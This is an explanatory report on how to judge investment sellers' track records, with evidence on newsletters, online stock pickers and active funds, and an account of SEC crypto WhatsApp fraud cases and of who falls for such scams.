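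A model could have found a small real advantage and still failed these tests, because by Gencay's own calculations it can take decades of new data to confirm a moderately good strategy. The tests also passed a strategy that Gencay had deliberately given access to future prices, and which reached a Sharpe ratio of 35. It passed because correcting for the number of trials doesn't correct for the use of future data.

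### How many others were there?

A buyer looking at an impressive record should ask how many others the seller tried, and where they are now.

For the newsletter with five big winners, the others are all its remaining picks. Five winners out of eight would be remarkable, but five out of 200 would be much less so. For the crypto app, the others are the strategies the company launched or simulated, including any it has withdrawn. One worthless strategy had about a one-in-seven chance of gaining 21 percent in three weeks. If there were ten such strategies and they moved independently, the chance that at least one gained that much would be 79 percent. Crypto strategies tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above one in seven.

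Sellers may not want to say how many attempts they made, and some may not have kept count. A buyer can then ignore the record so far and start a new one. Someone who has received ten correct predictions by mail can write down the next ten before paying for anything. A guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, and this time the sender can't switch to another recipient whose predictions happened to come true.

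Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, for doing much the same with their own strategy. They presented it at a conference and announced that they would publish its results for the next six months once that time had passed. Because the data for those months did not yet exist, nobody could have chosen the strategy for how well it did in them.

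## How often do newsletters and online stock pickers beat the market?

The financial journalist Mark Hulbert has spent decades keeping the kind of forward record that Leinweber and Sisk promised for a single strategy. Starting in 1980, his *Hulbert Financial Digest* logged investment newsletters' recommendations as they arrived and calculated what a subscriber who followed them would have earned. Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee* reports that he and his analysts subscribed anonymously. Because Hulbert kept the log, publishers couldn't omit losing picks from it the way they can from an advertisement.

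Hulbert also used prices that a subscriber could have obtained. Under the rules in Hulbert Ratings' *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records*, a stock recommended before the market opens enters the record at the average of that day's high and low prices. The calculation deducts commissions and trading spreads but not taxes.

The choice of price matters because a recommendation can move the stock. Brown, Cao-Alvira and Powers (2013), in *Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?*, followed 220 recommendations from one newsletter, which costs $995 a year. On the day of a recommendation and the day after, the stock rose about 2.1 percent more than its usual relationship to the market would predict. A publisher who measures gains from the price before publication counts that rise as profit, though many subscribers will have bought too late to earn it. Part of the rise later reversed, and the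 recommended portfolio earned no significant abnormal return over the nine years. (One of the three researchers had a business relationship with the newsletter's publisher, which if anything makes the unflattering result more believable.)

Most academic studies of newsletters use Hulbert's archive.

### Letters that time the market

Many newsletters tell readers how to split their money between stocks and cash, which is a bet on the direction of the whole market. *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) tested 237 of them from June 1980 to December 1992. An equal investment in every newsletter's portfolio would have earned 10.9 percent a year after trading costs, compared with 15.8 percent for the S&P 500.

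That comparison is unfair to the letters, because they often held cash and so took about half the market's risk. Graham and Harvey therefore compared each letter with a fixed mix of the S&P 500 and Treasury bills that had the same volatility. Of the 237 letters, 200 (84 percent) did worse than their mix. They also scaled each letter's positions to match the market's volatility, and 183 letters (77 percent) did worse than the market. Subscription fees are not deducted in either comparison.

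Guessing would also lose this comparison on average. A letter that switches at random between all stocks and all cash earns the same average return as a portfolio that stays half in each, but takes more risk. If stocks beat cash by 8 percentage points a year, random switching trails a steady mix of equal risk by about 1.7 points a year, before trading costs. The editors could therefore have gotten these poor results by guessing, without being worse than chance at predicting the market. On average, 58 percent of the letters increased their stock holdings before the market rose, but 53 percent increased them before it fell.

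Some newsletters did much worse than guessing. A reader of the Professional Timing Service who only moved between stocks and cash would have earned 12.1 percent a year, but one who also followed its advice to bet on falling prices would have lost 2.2 percent a year.

The best records also need checking. The Medical Technology Stock Letter returned 29.7 percent a year, but the S&P 500 returned 30.1 percent over the same months. Bob Nurock's best strategy returned 22.5 percent a year and beat the market by a wide margin, but he had seven entries in the archive, and another lost 11.8 percent a year.

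*Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) extended the work to 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found that the newsletters as a group had no special information about the market's direction. Harvey told the Los Angeles Times (*Newsletter Writers*) that by one measure only 16.5 percent of the newsletters had given valuable advice between the end of 1990 and the end of 1995. The best newsletter beat the passive alternative by 3.5 percentage points a year, and the worst trailed it by 20.7.

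Recent forecasters have done no better. The scoreboard beside LeCompte's *Classic Papers*, a summary of newsletter research, covers 1,206 predictions that 42 well-known market commentators have made since 2022. They were right 41 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for someone who always predicted a rise.

### Letters that pick stocks

The newsletter message concerns individual stocks, so studies of stock picking fit it better. *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick 1998) examined the complete recommendations of 153 newsletters over 17 years. The data included every transaction, so Metrick could compare each stock day by day with a benchmark of similar stocks. The average abnormal return was close to zero. No more newsletters had superior records than chance would produce, and the best record was no more extreme than one would expect from the best of 153.

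Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) reached the same conclusion about the average letter. LeCompte reports in *Classic Paper* that the recommended stocks returned 1.32 percent a month from 1980 to 1996, compared with 1.26 percent for the S&P 500. On $5,000, that difference is worth about $40 a year before trading costs, and the subscription in the newsletter message costs $300. The difference in returns disappeared when Jaffe and Mahoney compared the picks with stocks of similar size, price and valuation.

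These studies support firm conclusions about the average newsletter but not about any particular one. *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* (Metrick, 2002) gives the standard error for a typical portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years as about 3 percentage points a year. A newsletter whose picks beat their benchmark by 3 points a year through skill, an excellent result, would usually be hard to tell from a lucky one. Newsletters tend to recommend far fewer than 100 stocks, which makes the uncertainty larger.

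### Letters that disappear

Graham and Harvey kept every newsletter in their archive, including those that had closed. Some mutual fund studies at the time included only funds that had survived for at least 22 years. Graham and Harvey note that this rule would have left them with 13 of their 237 newsletters, the ones that lasted through the whole sample.

Going by the results they list, that would have changed the share of winners surprisingly little. Two of the 13 (15 percent) beat the mix with the same risk, compared with 16 percent of the whole archive. But a researcher needs the complete archive to find this out, and there is good reason to expect bias in general, since Jaffe and Mahoney found that letters with poor past performance were more likely to go out of business.

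Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter* (2026) lists average results for 13 newsletters that Hulbert began tracking between 1980 and 2023. Seven have beaten the Wilshire 5000, an index of nearly all US stocks, since then. By Sharpe ratio, six have beaten it and one has tied.

Ten years earlier, Hulbert's own summary was far bleaker. Kiplinger reports that fewer than 10 percent of the advisers with complete data had beaten the market between mid-1980 and January 2016. The two figures cover different periods, but they more likely differ because the list of tracked newsletters changed than because newsletters improved that much. The *Digest* closed in early 2016, and newsletters have since had to pay to be tracked, which publishers with bad records have little reason to do.

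None of the 13 letters that lasted from 1980 to 1992 in Graham and Harvey's study is in the 2026 table, but not all the missing letters failed. InvesTech Research, which Kiplinger called the top fund newsletter of the 15 years to 2016, is also absent. One letter in the table has sold no subscriptions since 2021 and remains there only because its editor still emails trades to Hulbert Ratings.

Of the eight letters that Hulbert has tracked since before 2001, seven beat the index, but none of the five that joined in 2013 or later did. This also suggests survivorship bias, because the older group had decades for its failures to drop out and the newer group has had less time. The evidence is not conclusive, since there are only 13 letters and the index itself did very well in the recent market.

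Even if the table were complete, it would not justify a subscription for the user with $5,000. Nate's Notes beat the index by the most, 5.7 percentage points a year, but its returns were more than twice as volatile as the market's. A $300 subscription would take 6 points from this user's return, which is more than that margin. On a $100,000 account, five of the 13 letters would have beaten the index by enough to cover the fee.

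### Do winners keep winning?

The average letter is poor, and Graham and Harvey's 1994 figures suggest that it is difficult to pick out the good ones. After adjusting for risk, a letter that had just beaten the S&P 500 for a year had a 37 percent chance of beating it the next year, compared with 32 percent for a letter that had just lost to it. After two winning years in a row, the chance was 48 percent.

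Losing was more common than winning and more likely to continue. The archive contains 168 cases of three straight losing years and 30 of three straight winning years. After three losing years, a newsletter had a 71 percent chance of losing again.

The 1997 study is more encouraging. It found that letters whose recent calls on the market's direction had been right may provide valuable information about future returns. Metrick looked for the same pattern among stock pickers, but the published version of that study, *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick, 1999), found no evidence of abnormal short-run persistence. Both results can be right because predicting the market and choosing stocks are different skills, so a streak in market timing is no reason to trust a list of stocks.

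Jaffe and Mahoney found modest evidence that letters with high raw returns went on to have high raw returns, but the pattern disappeared when they measured abnormal returns. This may explain why so many subscribers believe in streaks. A letter that recommends fast-growing companies will look good while investors favor such companies, but an investor could have earned much of that return from a cheap fund that held similar stocks.

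According to Kiplinger, Hulbert concluded after 36 years that short-term results are noise, but long-term results have some predictive value, particularly after adjusting for risk. This fits the studies fairly well. A long bad record is probably a stronger reason to avoid a newsletter than a short good record is to buy one.

### Online stock pickers

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 29,000 people who posted on StockTwits, a social network for traders, between July 2013 and January 2017. It estimated that 28 percent were skilled, 16 percent had no skill, and 56 percent had negative skill, meaning that their tips did worse than the benchmark. On average, the skilled group's tips beat the benchmark by 2.6 percentage points a month, while the negatively skilled group's trailed it by 2.3.

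Many people with winning records were only lucky, so the researchers estimated skill instead of counting winners. They assumed that each person's measured return is the sum of true skill and luck, chose a mathematical shape for the distribution of each, and found the mix of skilled, unskilled and negatively skilled people that best reproduced the spread of actual results. The 28 percent figure therefore depends on those shapes being roughly right. A later version, also titled *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2025), reports in its abstract only that a minority show skill.

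Popularity was a bad guide to skill, since the negatively skilled users had the most followers. Small investors' trades tended to follow these users' advice, while the skilled group's advice had little or no effect on trading. Posting habits were a better guide, as skilled users posted less often, made more negative comments, and were less inclined to chase stocks that had just risen. Skill also persisted to some extent from the first half of the sample to the second.

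Another study, covering 231 YouTube channels and about 46,000 videos from 2016 to 2022, found almost nothing that would help a viewer choose a channel. Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen, whose work is described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?*, used a language model to extract the recommendations and assumed that a viewer bought the day after each video and held for a year. Subscriber numbers, views and verified status did not predict a channel's results. Only a focus on crypto predicted better results, because of a few very successful calls, and those portfolios also had severe losses along the way.

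The median portfolio trailed the S&P 500 by 43 percentage points "over a one-year holding period". That figure is hard to take literally, because the index returned roughly 11 percent a year over the period, so the typical portfolio would have had to lose about 30 percent in an ordinary year. The gap may have built up over a longer time. The underperformance itself is easier to believe than its size. Papies says it held across different language models and ways of building the portfolio. The timing also explains it, since the recommended stocks had usually beaten the market before the video and lagged it afterward.

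The two studies disagree about whether a follower can spot good advice, but they tested different clues. Papies and Jacobsen mostly tested what a viewer can see on a channel's page, while Kakhbod and colleagues used each person's posting behavior, in a sample more than a hundred times larger. Accuracy also differs by platform. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research on Seeking Alpha, a site for longer investment articles, in which 56 percent of authors correctly predicted returns.

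### Funds with professional managers

Actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments, have the most complete records. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares them with real index funds, after fees. It starts with every fund that existed at the beginning of a period and counts a fund as a success only if it survived to the end and beat the average index fund of its type, so funds that closed count as failures.

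Over the ten years to June 2026, 25 percent of active funds succeeded. The rate was 20 percent for active US stock funds, 13 percent for those that hold large US companies, and 45 percent for active bond funds.

The share of funds that succeed depends heavily on the length of the period. In the year to June 2026, 38 percent of active US stock funds succeeded, nearly twice the ten-year share. At the other extreme, less than 1 percent of the funds that held large, fast-growing US companies twenty years ago have beaten their index rivals since, and 66 percent have closed. A seller who says many managers beat the market may be quoting a one-year figure.

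Cost is one of the few useful clues a buyer can check in advance. Over ten years, 33 percent of the cheapest fifth of active funds succeeded, compared with 20 percent of the most expensive fifth.

### Choosing the right comparison

The share of sellers who beat the market ranges from under 1 percent to over half in these sources, so an assistant could support almost any opinion by choosing its base rate. It should use the rate for a group that sold the same kind of advice over a similar period, including sellers who failed. If no such group exists, it should say so.

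| Seller | Closest evidence | Base rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that times the market | Graham and Harvey, 1980–1992 | 16 to 23 percent ahead after adjusting for risk | Old, and some editors appear several times |
| Letter that picks stocks | Metrick; Jaffe and Mahoney | Average abnormal return near zero | Old, and gives no share of winners |
| Person posting stock tips | Kakhbod and colleagues, 2013–2017 | 28 percent skilled | Depends on a statistical model |
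| Active US stock fund | Morningstar, ten years to June 2026 | 20 percent ahead | A fund that closed while ahead counts as a failure |

The second row applies to the newsletter message. The best single guess is that the picks will match a benchmark of similar stocks before costs, leaving the user about $300 a year behind after costs. The advertisement's five winning stocks barely change that guess.

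None of the table's rows fits the app message well. Titan was a registered adviser, but a three-week-old crypto strategy has little in common with a stock fund that lasted ten years. An assistant could use the fund figures to argue that beating a benchmark is hard, but not to estimate this product's chance of doing so. The WhatsApp group doesn't belong in the table, because all four rows describe real advice about real investments.

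A base rate from the 1980s and 1990s may also be out of date. Trading costs have fallen since then, which helps letters that trade often, but the editors' readers and rivals now have better data too. Judging by the recent fund figures, beating the market hasn't become easy, so the old newsletter results are probably still a fair starting point.

### What five good years add

An estimate of a newsletter's skill should start with the base rate and then be adjusted for the seller's own record. Suppose that 10 percent of newsletters are skilled. Skilled newsletters beat the market in 60 percent of years and unskilled ones in 45 percent, with each year independent of the others. A seller shows a newsletter that has beaten the market five years in a row.

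A skilled letter has a 7.8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of five straight wins, and an unskilled one has a 1.8 percent chance (0.45⁵). Among 1,000 letters, about 7.8 of the 100 skilled ones and 16.6 of the 900 unskilled ones will have five straight wins. The chance that a letter with five straight wins is skilled is 7.8 out of 24.4, or about 32 percent.

That is up from 10 percent, but the letter is still more likely to be unskilled than skilled. Its chance of beating the market next year is about 50 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for a letter with no record. A sixth win would raise the chance of skill to about 38 percent, and it would take eight in a row to raise it above 50 percent.

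Now suppose the seller runs a hundred letters, either all skilled or all unskilled, and shows only the best. A skilled seller will almost certainly have at least one letter with five wins, but an unskilled seller will have one 84 percent of the time. Seeing such a record therefore raises the chance that the seller is skilled only from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

This large drop depends on the hundred letters having the same skill, as they might if one editor wrote them all. If each had its own editor, and skill varied independently among them, a letter with five wins would still have a 32 percent chance of being skilled, because the other letters' records would not be evidence about its editor. A buyer therefore needs to know who chose the picks as well as how many other letters the seller publishes.

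The answers also depend on the assumed percentages:

| Assumptions | Chance of skill, seller's only letter | Chance of skill, best of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 12% |
| 2 percent of letters are skilled | 8% | 2% |
| 25 percent of letters are skilled | 58% | 28% |
| Unskilled letters win 34 percent of years | 66% | 23% |

The last row is plausible. Graham and Harvey's figures for repeat winners and losers imply that letters beat the market in about 34 percent of years overall. If unskilled letters win that rarely, luck is much less likely to produce five straight wins. An assistant would therefore be wrong to automatically dismiss a good record that is complete and was kept by someone other than the seller.

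Metrick describes a related argument about mutual funds from work with Klaas Baks and Jessica Wachter. They found that, given the funds' records, it makes sense for an investor to put some money with an active manager if they believe that just one manager in 10,000 has skill, defined as an expected abnormal return of 3 percent a year. Poor average results alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that nobody should ever pick an active fund. The test is harder for a newsletter, because its advice has to earn a subscriber with a small account enough to cover a fixed subscription price.

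### Why newsletters escape the adviser rules

Titan was accountable to the SEC for its advertisement because it was an investment adviser. Newsletter publishers often aren't investment advisers under US law. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

The U.S. Supreme Court decided how broadly this applies in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm and was convicted of offenses including misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank. The SEC revoked the firm's registration, but Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the SEC sued to stop them. One of the newsletters had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers.

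The Court sided with Lowe, holding that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personal advice, meaning advice fitted to a client's portfolio or needs, and not to license the press. Lowe's letters gave every subscriber the same advice. Despite Lowe's history, the Court considered them "bona fide", or genuine, because their content was disinterested and there was no evidence that Lowe traded in the stocks they discussed. They also counted as regular, although the main letter was supposed to appear twice a month and had only eight issues in 15 months. The ruling left in place a lower court's ban on Lowe advising subscribers individually by telephone or letter.

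In August 2024, a federal court in New York applied the exclusion to Seeking Alpha's online subscription service, even though users could customize what they saw, according to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*. The law firm warns that services that trade automatically for customers or provide model portfolios may still count as regulated advice.

A publisher outside the adviser rules doesn't have to follow the SEC's requirements for advisers' advertisements, such as showing returns after fees. But the Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive business practices, and securities fraud law still applies, as Wright, Stein and Watkins explain in *How to Make Money, Keep Your Money, and Sleep Well at Night*, a guide for financial publishers.

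A newsletter that isn't on the official register may still be legal, so its absence is little help in judging whether it is honest or any good. It is much more worrying when someone who offers to manage a user's money, or tells that user personally what to buy, isn't on the register.

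## How do high-pressure investment frauds work, and who loses money to them?

Even a seller who appears in official records may be a fraud. On August 27, 2026, the SEC charged 38 entities over false statements on Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the agency. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the entities used the filings to pass as legitimate American advisers and attract retail investors. The WhatsApp message probably comes from a related kind of fraud, whose operators keep the money instead of investing it.

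### What people report losing

The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both publish figures on American fraud losses. The agencies count different things, and some victims report to both, so adding the figures together would be a mistake.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion in the FBI's table, almost three times as much as the next category. Most of that was lost to crypto investment scams, which took $7.2 billion according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud*.

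The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Because AI is a tool rather than a type of fraud, some of this money is presumably also in the investment total. The count is probably too low, since victims who never notice that a video was fake can't report it.

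Americans reported a record $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, up 25 percent from the year before, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary program FRONTLINE. These reports cover every kind of fraud, online or not. The increase implies that reported losses for 2024 were about $12.7 billion. The FTC estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, roughly sixteen times as much.

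That estimate is much less certain than the reported figure because it depends heavily on how many victims the FTC assumes never report. It also covers all fraud, not just investment fraud. Multiplying the FBI's $8.6 billion by sixteen would probably overstate investment losses, since people who lose $100,000 are presumably more likely to report it than people who lose $50.

In Britain, the FCA (2026) found that 33 percent of adults believe they have seen an investment promotion that used AI in the past year. According to figures from the same release in Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 956 investment fraud reports that mentioned suspected AI in 2025/26, up from 193 in 2024/25. Part of that rise may be because people have become quicker to suspect AI. Victims of investment fraud of all kinds lost an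 average of £28,188 in 2025/26, according to the same article.

### From an advertisement to a frozen account

The case behind the WhatsApp message is *SEC v. Morocoin*. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that four investment clubs and three crypto platforms worked together from January 2024 to January 2025. The details here are the SEC's allegations, not a court's findings.

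The first contact was a social media ad inviting people to join a WhatsApp group. Some of the ads contained deepfakes (AI-generated videos that imitate real people) of prominent financial professionals.

In the group, the "professor" and the "assistant" sent out their signals, and some participants praised the signals and posted screenshots of winning trades. At least some of these participants appear to have been part of the scheme. Others may have been sincere, since a member who believes a fake profit is real can recommend the group as warmly as an accomplice.

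After gaining members' trust, the leaders recommended crypto and told them which platform to use. The platforms looked real, with live prices, a way to place orders and an account balance. Members paid by bank transfer to supposed "merchants" or "dealers", by handing cash to a courier, or by sending crypto to wallets whose owners don't have to identify themselves. The same amount then appeared in the member's account, although no trading took place.

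The accounts showed losses as well as profits. In both cases, the leaders promoted "security token offerings" as the best way to earn more or win back losses. They compared these offerings to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

One of these tokens, NNET, supposedly came from a company developing brain-computer interfaces, but the company did not exist. One club's assistant told members they could increase their money by at least 500 percent in a week, and another club's professor promised "a 0 risk advantage". An investor who bought at $2 a token saw the price pass $16 in his account. Another gave $50,000 in cash to a courier and came to believe he had made about $300,000.

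Many members deposited more money for these offerings or took out "loans" from the scheme. The loans cost the operators nothing because the money was imaginary, but any victim who repaid one had to use real money.

According to the SEC's alert on group chats, when members tried to withdraw money, the defendants justified the usual fee by claiming that an SEC investigation was about to freeze the accounts. The excuse is clever because it makes the SEC look like the threat just when a victim might want to call the agency.

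Most of the losses came late in the scheme, from the token offerings and the advance fees. A user who tells an assistant that they have already sent $500 may therefore have most of the loss still ahead of them, so a warning can still be useful.

Operators of these schemes often let a victim withdraw a small sum early on. They can pay it out of the victim's own deposit, and it makes the victim much more confident in the scheme. Karen and Michael, two victims in WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible*, both invested small amounts at first and saw their investments multiply on the screen almost immediately. They discovered the problem only when they tried to cash out.

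### The same script in 2026

In September 2026, the SEC sued the operators of another platform, Cryptoaiml, which allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 Americans between August 2024 and March 2025. Romero (2026) details the complaint in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* and notes that no court has ruled on it.

The group's leader in this case impersonated the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using biographical details from the firm's website. The group claimed that its AI signals were 98 percent accurate. Even if that were true, a few large losses could wipe out the gains, as they can for option sellers. To address that worry, the leaders promised VIP members that Citadel would bear up to 90 percent of their trading risk.

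Within 14 days of incorporating, Cryptoaiml also registered as a money services business with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and filed a Form D with the SEC, which is a notice that a company is selling securities without registering them. The company then told investors on its website that the SEC had certified the platform, but filing a Form D only notifies the SEC. Cryptoaiml's form also allegedly named an executive who doesn't seem to exist.

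The operators encouraged investors to sell securities in their brokerage and retirement accounts to pay for the crypto trades. When investors tried to withdraw, they learned that their accounts were "locked" and that unlocking them would cost extra. The SEC traced almost $12 million in crypto through four main wallets and out of the country, compared with about $0.5 million in ordinary currency.

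The SEC sued a second platform, TSAI Pro, on the same day. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that TSAI Pro offered to rent AI trading bots to customers, who lost more than $2.5 million.

A larger case followed on November 19. The SEC alleges that more than 1,500 investors lost at least $37 million, or roughly $25,000 each, according to CoinLab's *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37M crypto scheme* (2026). The scheme allegedly ran from August 2024 to May 2026 through four successive pairs of fake advisers and fake platforms, each pair with new names. An assistant that searches for complaints about a new name may find none, and it would be wrong to treat that as a good sign. The *Newsfile SEC Press Digest* (2026) adds that the eight entities were based in Colorado but their operators were probably overseas.

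### Why the pitch works

The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) analyzed undercover recordings of fraudsters' sales pitches. FINRA's educational material now focuses on five tactics used in such pitches. The fraudster promises riches, borrows the authority of a trusted name, suggests that everyone else is buying, claims that the offer is scarce, and does the target a small favor in the hope of a larger one in return. The WhatsApp message uses most of these tactics. Members post their profits, the offer closes tonight, and the group has been giving out signals that it says come from AI.

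Recordings show which tactics fraudsters use, but not how well the tactics work. The evidence on that is uneven.

Promises of riches attract many people. In *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013), the FINRA Investor Education Foundation asked Americans aged 40 and over about typical sales claims, and more than four in ten found an annual return of 110 percent appealing. They wouldn't necessarily have paid, but their interest gives a fraudster the chance to keep selling.

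The evidence on favors is older and comes from the laboratory. Regan (1971), in *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance*, had an accomplice give some participants a soft drink and later ask them to buy raffle tickets. Those participants bought about twice as many tickets as participants who had received nothing. Buying raffle tickets puts far less money at risk than investing life savings, although most people also value free trading tips more than a soft drink.

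Fake endorsements and licenses may work partly because they are hard to detect. In the FCA's November research, 62 percent of British adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI, but only 49 percent thought they could tell whether a recording of a well-known person was fake. In its complaint against Morocoin, the SEC also treats the false licenses as important to the victims, because the licenses made the platforms seem legitimate.

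Scarcity puts off about as many people as it attracts. The FCA asked UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments about a "last chance to buy" offer. Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026) reports that 36 percent said it would make them more cautious. AiSeek's *FCA survey* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that 37 percent said it could make them hurry. Only 5 percent said a graph of rising prices would make them suspicious of the pressure it creates, which helps explain why fake platforms display such graphs.

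Scaring off a third of the audience hardly matters to a fraudster who can advertise to millions, though it would be a problem for a shop with a limited number of customers. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that fraudsters benefit from an implausible story because answering each reply takes time, so they want skeptics to drop out before the conversation starts. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement, but it would explain why someone would promise 500 percent in a week when 15 percent a year would fool more people.

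Honest sellers use most of these tactics too, so an assistant can't treat them as proof of fraud. Software companies offer free trials, and legitimate newsletters print testimonials and run discounts that end on Friday. If the assistant warned against every offer with a deadline, it would warn users against many sound ones. The tactics are much stronger evidence of fraud when a stranger chooses an unknown platform for the buyer and the buyer can't reverse the payment.

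### What excitement and anger do

Deadlines and fast-rising balances also create strong emotions. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such emotions make people easier to mislead.

Researchers recruited adults aged 30 to 40 and 65 to 85 and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of a laboratory task. The versions aimed to produce a strong positive emotion such as excitement, a strong negative one such as anger, or a calm state. Participants then looked at misleading advertisements and said how much they wanted to buy the products. Among those who felt the intended emotion, both the positive and negative versions increased the intention to buy. The effect did not differ significantly between the age groups.

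The effect of negative emotion is the more surprising result, and it fits the Morocoin scheme well. A member whose account showed a loss, or who feared it was about to be frozen, faced a different kind of pressure from one who seemed to be getting rich, but both were asked to send more money while upset or excited.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The effect shrank among participants who did not feel the intended emotion. Comparing only those who did feel it loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who react strongly to a game may also react strongly to advertisements. The researchers also measured intentions to buy consumer products in a laboratory, not payments to a fraudster. Their suggestion to postpone financial decisions until one is calm is still sensible, because waiting a day does little harm if the offer is honest.

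### Old and ignorant?

The evidence partly supports the common belief that fraud victims are elderly, but it largely contradicts the belief that they know little about money.

Older people lose more money to internet crime. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, an American organization for people over 50. The two groups are roughly the same size, so the older one lost considerably more per person. But older people tend to have more savings, so their higher losses don't necessarily mean they fall for fraud more often.

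In the 2013 FINRA Foundation survey, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those in their forties to have been targeted and to have lost money. Age seems to matter, though some of the difference may come from whom fraudsters choose to approach.

In the *Investor Fraud Study*, victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on questions about financial literacy, so ignorance of finance is a poor explanation for why people fall for it. Someone needs money and some interest in investing to lose money in a fake investment, and people with both tend to know more about finance than people with neither. The higher scores therefore probably don't mean that knowledge makes people vulnerable.

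Comparing victims with other investors avoids part of this problem. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) surveyed known victims and a sample of general investors. The victims tended to be older and male. They traded more often, cared more about wealth and possessions, and were more likely to have bought investments after a sales call, an email, a television advertisement or a free-meal seminar.

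These habits are more useful than age for understanding how people become victims. Someone who often buys from strangers gives fraudsters more chances, even if they judge each offer as well as anyone else. But the survey can't establish that the habits cause the losses. People answered it after the fraud, when their attitudes may have changed, and known victims may differ from the many who never report the fraud.

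Reporters for the Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation interviewed 58 Americans who had lost money to online scams. The victims were 32 to 90 years old and included doctors, IT professionals and academics with advanced degrees. Each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Because reporters choose whom to interview, these cases can't show how common each type of victim is, but they do show that highly educated people can lose money to scams.

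Younger people may be taking more risks than they realize. In the FCA's research, 74 percent of British adults under 35 said they could identify an AI investment scam, more than in any other age group. More than half believed they had seen an AI-generated promotion in the past year. Yet only 38 percent would check whether a firm was authorized before investing, compared with 73 percent of people over 65. These answers don't measure losses, so they don't show that younger people lose more.

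An assistant should therefore stay alert to fraud even when a user is 30 or writes fluently about Sharpe ratios, and it shouldn't lecture a retired user about an ordinary index fund. What the user has been asked to do, and by whom, is better evidence of fraud than the assistant's guesses about the user.

### People who don't know yet

The FBI has direct evidence of how often people realize they are being defrauded. In January 2024 it launched Operation Level Up, which looks for victims of crypto investment fraud while they are still paying. TribLive reports that agents find these people through social media and public information about crypto transactions, then phone them.

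By April 2026, the FBI had notified almost 9,000 victims and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. That is about $62,000 per person. The savings are a rough estimate because nobody can observe how much more these people would have paid.

NBC Miami reports that 76 percent of the roughly 4,323 people the FBI had notified at an earlier stage, or about 3,300, had been unaware that they were being scammed. The share may have changed since, and it applies only to victims the FBI found, but it is far too high to be an artifact of how the FBI found them. Most of these victims believed that they were investing with a trusted friend or romantic partner.

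In the WhatsApp message, the user asks how to buy crypto, not whether the group is honest. Judging by the FBI's figures, the user may never have considered fraud, so an assistant could be wrong to assume that they had weighed that risk and decided to go ahead.

Telling victims that they are being defrauded is not easy. Speaking to TribLive, supervisory special agent Julia MacBeth described the calls as "trying to disrupt everything that they believe is true". The calls also resemble the start of many scams, because a stranger claims to be from the government and wants to talk about the victim's money.

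Fraudsters exploit that resemblance. The FBI warns that some impersonate its staff and approach people who have already lost money, offering to recover it or claiming to have done so. Simon, a widower in the Associated Press investigation, lost $800,000 to someone he had met online. Another scammer then offered, for a further payment, to put him in touch with the Secret Service to get the money back. Only one of the 58 victims in that investigation recovered any money, and it came from her bank.

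## Why do people believe selected records, and what corrects them?

The people the FBI phoned had believed false account balances. A mutual fund company has to advertise true returns, but it can choose which of its funds to advertise, and readers tend to treat the chosen returns as typical. Koehler and Mercer (2009) call this error selection neglect. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, they measured how selective the advertisements were and then tested how investors respond to them.

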